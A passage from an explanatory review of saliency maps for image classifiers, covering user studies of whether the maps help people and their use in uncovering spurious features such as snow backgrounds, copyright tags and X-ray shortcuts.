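Saliency maps have done worst as advice to someone who has to classify an image, which is how many people would hope to use them. Müller found no convincing evidence that they help with everyday objects. This is not surprising, because people can already recognise a cat or a chair on their own.

Saliency maps didn't help people with harder images either. Chu and colleagues (2020) asked people to estimate the age of faces with the help of a classifier, and adding maps did not improve the estimates. People probably already knew where to look, but not how to estimate an age from wrinkles. They were about as accurate with distorted maps as with normal ones.

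Teaching is an exception. In two studies, people who saw maps as feedback while learning to distinguish similar categories, such as related species, later classified images more accurately than people trained without maps. In both studies, the classifier had already learned a useful distinction, and the maps drew attention to details that a novice would miss. In a study of experienced chess players, one type of map helped them choose moves, but two others made them play worse because they highlighted too few or too many positions.

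Whether a map helps also depends on whether the classifier is right. Maps helped people predict or assess the classifier mostly when it was wrong, but helped them classify the image themselves only when it was correct. For example, a highlighted patch of snow can help an auditor spot a mistake, but it distracts someone trying to identify the animal.

Plain saliency maps did worse in 76% of the 25 studies that compared them with extended maps or other types of explanation. Combining a map with images or concepts that suggest what the network detected consistently gave better results than the map alone. But many of these studies come from researchers presenting a new method, and Müller notes that such researchers often design the comparison to bring out its advantages.

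### Comparing the map with one's own

Whether a map helps depends on how people interpret it. In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang and colleagues propose that people treat a classifier much as they treat another person, expecting it to decide as they would unless they have other information. When they see a map, they compare it with the maps they would draw to justify each possible answer, and shift their prediction of the classifier's answer towards those whose maps are more similar.

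The theory expresses this with Bayes' rule. In words, a person's belief in an answer after seeing the map is proportional to their earlier belief multiplied by how well the map fits that answer. In symbols,

P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) · P(c | x) / Σ_c′ p(e | c′, x) · P(c′ | x)

Here x is the image, e is the map and c is a possible answer from the classifier. P(c | x) is the person's belief before seeing the map, and p(e | c, x) is how likely they would be to give this map as a reason for answer c. The sum runs over all possible answers so that the final beliefs add up to one.

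The fit between map and answer depends on similarity:

p(e | c, x) = λ · exp(−λ · (1 − s))

where s is the cosine similarity between the map on display and the map the person would draw for answer c. It is 1 if the maps have the same pattern and 0 if they do not overlap. The number λ sets how quickly the fit declines as the maps become less similar. It is the theory's only adjustable parameter.

Suppose a person who sees the barn photograph thinks there is an 80% chance that the classifier will answer "barn" and a 20% chance that it will answer "flagpole". The saliency map highlights the weathervane. The map has a similarity of 0.9 to the one this person would draw for "flagpole" and 0.3 to the one they would draw for "barn". With λ = 3, the probability they assign to "flagpole" rises from 20% to 60%. If the map highlighted the building instead, so that the similarities were reversed, the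 probability they assign to "barn" would rise from 80% to 96%.

Yang and colleagues tested the theory on 89 photographs, 59 of which ResNet-50 had misclassified. Participants predicted whether the network had given each photograph its true label or a particular wrong one. One group of 41 did this without saliency maps, and another group of 46 did it with them. The formula used the first group's answers as people's beliefs before seeing a map. Separate groups outlined the regions they considered important, 65 people for the true label and 72 for the wrong one, and the average outlines served as the maps people would draw.

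Without maps, participants expected the network to give the true label in 73% of trials, although it did so for only 34% of the photographs. Maps made their predictions about 14 percentage points more accurate when the network was wrong and slightly less accurate when it was right. Accuracy improved by 8 points on average, but for 33 of the 89 photographs, participants predicted less accurately with the map.

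The theory's predictions for individual photographs had a rank correlation of 0.86 with participants' responses. This analysis was not preregistered, and the correlation is high partly because the formula starts from other people's answers to the same photographs. The full formula predicted responses significantly better than the earlier beliefs alone, which is better evidence for the theory because it shows that its account of the map improves the predictions. The formula also did better than a version that compared the maps by adding up the differences between their pixels.

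### When maps lead to overtrust

The theory describes what people expect a classifier to answer, and the experiment did not measure how much they rely on the classifier. But the same reasoning can explain some cases of overtrust. People who find an image easy to classify tend to expect the classifier to get it right. If the map then resembles the one they would draw for the correct answer, they become more confident that the classifier is right, even if it is wrong.

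The fox problem shows why a map may fail to correct this expectation. If a person would mark the animal's head for both "kit fox" and "red fox", any map is equally similar to both drawings. The formula then leaves the earlier belief unchanged, however often the classifier confuses the two. A map can correct overtrust only if the classifier's mistake involves a region that people would associate with a different answer. A map can also make people expect a mistake from an accurate classifier that uses an unexpected region.

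Several studies that Müller reviewed measured reliance and found that maps made people agree with the classifier more often without making their own decisions more accurate. In a 2023 study by Maehigashi and colleagues, maps that highlighted sensible areas led people to accept predictions whether or not they were correct, so a more plausible map can make people worse at checking the classifier.

Saliency maps can also make people misjudge when to trust a classifier without increasing their trust overall. Cau and colleagues (2023) found that maps made people agree more with the classifier's low-confidence predictions but less with its high-confidence ones.

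### Do automatic metrics predict usefulness?

The available comparisons give little support for choosing a saliency method by its score on an automatic metric, although doing so would take less time and money than a user study. Nguyen and colleagues correlated participants' accuracy with three measures of how well a map locates the object, including the pointing game. The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and between −0.12 and 0.07 for Grad-CAM on the dog dataset and extremal perturbation on both datasets.

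Unlike localisation measures, which test plausibility, the deletion test is a faithfulness metric. Colin and colleagues found no positive relationship between its results and their Utility scores. The least useful methods for the husky and leaf problems were among those with the best deletion scores. Faithfulness still matters, because people can't learn much about a network from a map unrelated to it, and the control maps did not improve predictions significantly. But beyond that minimum, the deletion test did not identify the methods from which people learned most. People also have to be able to read the map, and the deletion test itself has faults.

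Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, compared Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and LIME on a wider range of measures. Just under 170 graduates in information and communication technology took part, and each saw maps from one method. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, they studied three photographs with maps and estimated ResNet50's accuracy on that class. They then judged which of six further photographs the model would classify correctly.

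The methods ranked differently depending on the measure:

| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimated accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong judgements about single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion score (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
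| Share of the map on the object (higher is better) | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

Guided backpropagation did best on four of the seven automatic metrics, including deletion and localisation, but people estimated the network's accuracy significantly better with Grad-CAM. On single photographs, Grad-CAM's advantage was significant only over LIME. Participants' trust in the maps and in the classifier was about the same with all three methods, and they found the explanations equally satisfying. The study had no group without maps, so it can't show whether any of the methods helped.

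Kares and colleagues also tested whether better metric scores went with better estimates for the same method. The relationship was significant for 12 of the 21 combinations of metric and method, but in seven of these, better scores went with worse estimates. For example, people made better estimates with maps that changed more when the image changed slightly, although developers usually consider such sensitivity a fault. Localisation was among the more promising metrics, since better scores went with better estimates for two of the three methods.

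These relationships are less certain than they might seem from the number of participants, because each is based on only 12 classes. If the network happened to be easier to judge on classes with large, central objects, higher localisation scores would correlate with better estimates even if the maps had no effect. The localisation result also conflicts with the weak correlations that Nguyen and colleagues found, though the two studies used different tasks.

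### Would experts benefit more?

A reasonable objection to this evidence is that it comes mostly from laypeople rather than experts. A radiologist may know what a faint shadow means once a map highlights it, and an engineer may recognise a pattern of failure that a layperson would miss. Of the studies that Müller reviewed, 69.1% used general image collections such as ImageNet. At least 61.8% used laypeople, while only 8.8% involved experts in the subject of the images and 5.9% involved AI experts.

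In the few studies of subject experts, saliency maps rarely helped. They usually did not improve medical experts' classifications compared with no explanation, and they did not help experts identify mines in sonar images. Sayres and colleagues (2019) found that maps helped doctors only when the disease was present and the classifier was correct. When the image was normal, some doctors trusted the maps too much and diagnosed a disease that was not there.

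Experts may also need different maps from less experienced users. In a 2024 study of bone fractures by Famiglini and colleagues, more experienced radiologists benefited more from detailed maps than from coarse ones. Less experienced radiologists did better with an ordinary heatmap than with one that used red and blue to show whether a fracture was present or absent. Averaging the results of both groups could hide a benefit to one of them.

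Nguyen and colleagues repeated their ImageNet test with 11 machine-learning experts, all doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers. The five who used Grad-CAM judged 68.0% of the labels correctly, compared with 76.7% for the six who used similar training images. The groups are far too small for a firm conclusion, but the results don't suggest that knowing how Grad-CAM works makes it more useful for verification. AI developers say in interviews that saliency maps help them find faults in their models, but that is a different task from checking one label at a time.

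The objection is strongest for finding a small target in a large image, a task the review could not assess. Research on visual inspection, such as searching X-rays of luggage, shows that correct highlights help people find targets, while wrong ones make them miss targets or report false ones. Finding a tumour on a scan is a similar problem, because the doctor's main difficulty may be noticing it. Müller excluded the target-detection studies she found because they compared people who had both the classifier's advice and a map with people who had neither. A study of what the map adds would have to show the classifier's diagnosis to both groups of doctors and the map to only one.

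## Can saliency maps reveal a classifier that relies on the wrong feature?

Saliency maps have exposed several classifiers that relied on a spurious feature, such as the snow behind a wolf or a copyright tag on photographs of horses. Müller found the most consistent evidence of a benefit when maps were used to find such faults. Yet in controlled tests, people with maps often failed to reject a faulty classifier, especially when nobody had told them what to look for. Maps work best when the feature has a definite place in the image and someone follows up by testing whether the classifier relies on it.

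### Why accuracy doesn't show the problem

Training rewards a network for predicting the labels, whether or not the features it uses belong to the object. If a tag appears only on photographs of horses, it is a reliable sign of a horse and easier to detect than the horse itself, because it always looks much the same. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, a review of such shortcuts, lists backgrounds, textures and watermarks in photographs, and hospital identifiers and scanner properties in medical images.

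Developers usually measure accuracy on images held back from the same collection, where the tag also appears on horses, so a classifier that relies on the tag scores well. Ribeiro and colleagues measured this effect in their newsgroup classifier, which used words such as "Posting" to tell atheism from Christianity. They trained a second version after removing many of these words from the messages. On held-back messages, the original was right 94.0% of the time and the cleaned version 88.6%. On 1,638 web pages about the same two subjects, the original was right only 57.3% of the time and the cleaned version 69.0%, so a developer who compared them only on held-back messages would have chosen the one that was less accurate on the web pages.

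*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) describes similar cases in medicine, where classifiers detect a collapsed lung partly from chest drains. Doctors insert a drain to treat the condition, so the classifiers recognise patients who already have a diagnosis. In two large X-ray collections, the classifiers performed worse when images with drains were excluded from the test.

### Huskies, wolves and snow

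In the best-known demonstration, Ribeiro and colleagues built a bad classifier on purpose. They chose 20 training photographs so that every wolf stood on snow and no husky did, and trained a simple classifier on features from an early layer of the Inception network. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

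Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers but no explanations. The classifier was wrong about two of them, a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered again.

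| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the conditions made the problem easy to spot. The two mistakes were a strong clue, and nearly half the students had suspected the snow before they saw any explanation. The snow was also a large, familiar part of the scene, so anyone who saw it highlighted could guess what was wrong. The study had no control group that answered the questions twice without explanations, so some students may have changed their minds only because they had looked at the photographs for longer.

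### The tag on the horses

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a fault that nobody planted. The paper compares a deep network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patches of the image statistically. The comparison was on PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used collection of 9,963 photographs. For horses, the two performed almost equally well, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

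The network's LRP maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's often highlighted the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag at the bottom, because they came from the same online collection of horse pictures. Researchers had used the dataset for years without noticing this.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the photographs. When they removed the tag from a picture of a horse, the Fisher vector classifier no longer labelled it a horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it a horse. These edits are stronger evidence than the maps because they directly test whether the tag changes the output.

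The tag was first found by looking through maps by hand, which is slow and can miss rare features. If a feature appears in a fifth of a class's photographs, a random sample of five has a 33% chance of missing it. If it appears in one photograph out of 100, even a random sample of 50 will miss it about 60% of the time.

Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which groups the maps automatically:

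1. Compute an LRP map for every test photograph of a class.
2. Shrink each map to the same small grid, here 20 by 20 cells.
3. Link each map to the maps most similar to it, which produces a network of links.
4. Calculate the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes these links. Four completely separate groups would give exactly four eigenvalues of zero, and four loosely connected groups give four small values followed by a jump.
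5. Show the groups to a person, who decides whether each one makes sense.

For the Fisher vector classifier and the class "horse", SpRAy found four groups of saliency maps. The maps in one group highlighted a horse and rider, and those in another highlighted hurdles and other objects from riding competitions. The other two groups highlighted the tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. Grouping the photographs themselves did not separate the tagged ones, because the tag covers few pixels.

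SpRAy revealed a new fault in the deep network. To make photographs square, the developers had filled the empty strips by repeating the pixels at the border. In many pictures of aeroplanes, this produced plain blue strips at the top and bottom, and a small group of maps highlighted them. People who had inspected maps of all 20 classes by hand had missed this pattern. Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the effect by filling the strips in other ways. Random noise lowered the aeroplane score most, while sky blue lowered it much less. This fault was milder than the reliance on the horse tag, because the network did not depend mainly on the strips to recognise aeroplanes.

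The grouping works because a cell in one map can be compared with the same cell in another, so it would be less useful for a feature that appears in a different place in every photograph. Ribeiro and colleagues developed a method for LIME that selects a small, varied set of explanations for a person to read, but they used it only for text because superpixels in different photographs do not correspond to each other as words in different documents do.

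### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

In 2020, several groups reported classifiers that detected COVID-19 accurately from chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee found in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020) that such systems relied on confounding factors rather than signs of disease, and failed in new hospitals. The way researchers had collected the training data made this likely, because when images with COVID-19 come from one source and images without it come from another, any difference in how the sources produce X-rays predicts the label.

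According to *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, DeGrave and colleagues combined explanation methods such as saliency maps with generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images. Such a network can redraw an X-ray to look like one from the other class, and the changes may include differences in contrast or texture that are hard to mark on a saliency map.

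They also warn that accuracy at another hospital doesn't prove that a classifier uses signs of disease. For example, if both hospitals use portable scanners for their sickest patients, a classifier that recognises portable scanners could do well at both.

### What happened with planted faults

The famous cases show that saliency maps can expose a spurious feature, but not how often they do. If a map misses a fault and nobody finds it another way, the failure is never published. Controlled tests avoid this bias because the researchers plant the fault themselves.

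In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted four kinds of fault and compared up to 15 saliency methods on them.

The researchers placed every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest, then trained a network to tell birds from dogs. The network was 97% accurate on pictures of sky and bamboo with no animal in them, which confirmed that it had learned the backgrounds. The saliency maps gave importance to the background. Their similarity to a reference map, which took account of how each method scored the background on its own, ranged from 0.78 to 0.98, where 1 means identical. But two of the methods scored below 0.08 against a simpler reference map that marked the whole background equally. The scores are therefore better evidence that the maps give importance to the background than that one method does so better than another.

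When a network was trained with 10% of its labels flipped, its map for a mislabelled photograph looked much the same as the map from a network trained with the correct label, with a similarity of 0.73 to 0.99. A developer could not use such maps to find the mislabelled photographs.

Replacing the upper layers' weights with untrained ones hardly changed the maps produced by guided backpropagation, deconvolution and some versions of LRP, as in the randomisation tests described earlier.

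**Unfamiliar images.** In one experiment, networks trained on other things, such as handwritten digits, were given pictures of clothing. The digit network's gradient maps looked fairly similar to those from a network trained on clothing (a similarity score of 0.70), even though the two sets of maps ranked the pixels in unrelated orders. Someone judging the maps by eye might not notice that the digit network had never learned about clothing.

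Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw photographs of dogs, the predicted breeds and maps made with the gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients. They rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The median rating for a sound classifier was 4 with the gradient, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with Integrated Gradients.

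Participants firmly rejected classifiers with wrong labels, reset weights or unfamiliar breeds, mostly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong. The maps were the main clue only for the classifier that relied on backgrounds. Most participants noticed that its maps did not highlight what they expected, but this did not always lead them to reject it. The median ratings were 2, 2 and 3, and some people still recommended it. Adebayo and colleagues point out that participants might rely less on the labels in a field where they can't judge them, such as an unfamiliar kind of scan.

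### When nobody knows what to look for

A developer who already suspects that a classifier relies on a hospital tag can choose images that contain the tag and check whether the maps highlight it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the developer has no such suspicion. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and made either a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background predict a class.

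To confirm that a classifier relied on the feature, they added it to images that the classifier had assigned to other classes:

spurious score = images that move to the feature's class / images tested

A classifier counted as "spurious" if this score was above 0.85 and "normal" if it was below 0.1 for every class and feature. With 200 test images, at least 171 would have to change class for a classifier to be called spurious.

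When an image contained the tag, the maps of a spurious classifier usually highlighted it, but the maps of a normal classifier often did too. For these images, the table shows how closely each method's maps matched a reference that marks only the tag.

| Method | Hand X-rays, spurious | Hand X-rays, normal | Dogs, spurious | Dogs, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
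| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

For dogs, the gradient maps matched the reference better when the classifier did not use the tag. A highlighted tag is therefore a reason to test whether the classifier relies on the tag, but it isn't enough to conclude that it does. Sharp lettering on a plain background may get high saliency values for the same reason that edges do.

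Adebayo and colleagues then compared the two classifiers' maps for images without the tag, which may be the only images a developer has. If the maps look alike, they don't help a developer detect the problem. On hand X-rays, the maps from guided backpropagation were very similar (0.75). The other methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which is only weak similarity by the paper's rule of thumb. These scores alone don't rule out a clue in the maps. But a developer has only one of the two classifiers and so can't compare their maps, and the maps can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image.

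The user study addresses the question more directly. It had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers told only one of the two groups about possible spurious features. Besides SmoothGrad, they tested a ranking of influential training images and TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a class depends on a concept the user chooses. The table shows the median rating on the same 1-to-5 scale.

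| Explanation | Not told, normal | Not told, spurious | Told, normal | Told, spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among unwarned participants, those with SmoothGrad maps rated the spurious classifier 3, one point below the normal one, while those without explanations rated the two equally. The maps may have raised some doubt, but a 3 is the middle of the scale, not a rejection. A warning did not change the median ratings with SmoothGrad. Participants rejected the spurious classifier only when they had both a warning and TCAV, probably because TCAV tests the suspected concept by name.

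*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious features. Like the similarity scores above, it evaluates explanations by comparing those of spurious classifiers with those of normal ones. A measurable difference means the explanations contain information about the fault, but a person looking at a single classifier may still not recognise it.

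### Why a tag is easier to find than a blur

In the 2022 study, all the saliency methods struggled to reveal reliance on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about the blur. Highlighting a tag's location almost identifies it as the feature, but blur is a property of a large area. If a map highlights the background, the viewer sees grass or a wall and has to guess whether its colour, content or sharpness matters.

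A feature of the whole image is harder still. Suppose a classifier for grey images of 224 by 224 pixels relies only on average brightness:

S = 20 · (average brightness of all 50,176 pixels)

The gradient is 20/50,176, or about 0.0004, at every pixel, so the map is flat even though brightening the whole image by 0.1 raises the score by 2. If the classifier instead used the average brightness of a tag of 20 by 20 pixels, the gradient would be 0.05 at those 400 pixels and 0 elsewhere, and the tag would stand out. Both maps are faithful, but only the second helps the viewer identify the feature the classifier uses.

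Such features occur in real data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that the images with and without COVID-19 in COVIDx, an early public X-ray collection, differed in sharpness and contrast. Three other collections, assembled by medical professionals, had no such differences. The method uses networks called detectives, each of which responds to one kind of shortcut, instead of saliency maps. It checks whether a detective can separate the positive images from the negative ones better than chance. This automates part of the search, but only for shortcuts that someone has thought of. The method examines the data rather than the classifier, so a developer still has to find out whether a particular classifier uses the shortcut.

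### From a map to a test

The successful cases and the controlled tests conflict less than they seem to, because they measured different things. In the successful cases, the feature was in a definite place: snow on the ground, a tag in a corner, strips along a border. The investigators also had something to compare, such as two revealing mistakes, a second classifier or a whole class of maps. Lapuschkin and colleagues could then test their suspicion by editing images and running the classifier again. Participants in the controlled studies had to judge a classifier from the images and explanations they were given, and could not run such tests.

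This supports using maps as a source of hypotheses. A developer could proceed as follows:

1. Compute maps for many images of one class, including misclassified ones, and group similar maps.
2. Look for groups that highlight something other than the object, and name a possible feature, such as "a tag at the bottom left".
3. Remove the feature from images that contain it and check whether the class score falls.
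4. Add it to images of other classes and calculate the spurious score.
5. Make a comparable edit elsewhere, such as adding a meaningless tag of the same size, to check that the edit itself isn't responsible.
6. Measure accuracy on new images in which the feature no longer predicts the class.

Suppose adding the horse tag to 200 photographs of other objects makes the classifier label 180 of them "horse", while a meaningless tag does so for only 6. The spurious score is 0.90 for the horse tag and 0.03 for the control, so the classifier responds to this particular tag rather than to just any lettering in the corner. To test brightness, contrast or blur, the developer can change the whole image in small steps and record the score at each step.

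The procedure can confirm a suspicion, but it can't rule out that a classifier relies on a spurious feature. Even if the maps show nothing unusual, such a feature may be missing from the sample, spread over the whole image, or hidden within the object, like a texture that happens to be common in one class.

### Using maps in training

Once developers know about a spurious feature, they can often fix the data, for example by cropping out the tag. In an experiment with text, Ribeiro and colleagues asked people without machine-learning expertise to read LIME explanations of the newsgroup classifier and mark words to delete. Each of the three rounds had new participants, who spent an average of 3.6 minutes on the task. The three rounds therefore took just under 11 minutes and produced a classifier that did much better on the web pages.

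Deleting a word is simple, but a background can't be deleted so easily. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) lists another option, explanation regularisation, which Ross and colleagues used in 2017. People mark the parts that the model should ignore, and training penalises attributions there. A simple version minimises

classification error + λ · Σ m_i · a_i²

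where a_i is the attribution of pixel i, m_i is 1 for pixels to ignore and 0 for the rest, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If a tag's 400 pixels each have an attribution of 0.05, they add 400 × 0.0025 = 1 to the sum, and the network can reduce this by relying less on the tag.

Conversely, Saliency-R1, the 2026 training method by Gong and colleagues described earlier, rewards attributions inside a marked box, which should discourage the model from using the background.

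Both approaches need someone to mark the right or wrong region, so they help little with a feature that nobody has noticed or that has no location. They also depend on the map being faithful. For example, when the score is saturated, the gradient is 0 even for a feature that raised the score, so a penalty on gradients would have no effect, and the network could keep relying on the feature. After training with such a penalty, a developer should repeat the test with edited images, because the maps may look right while the classifier still responds to the tag.
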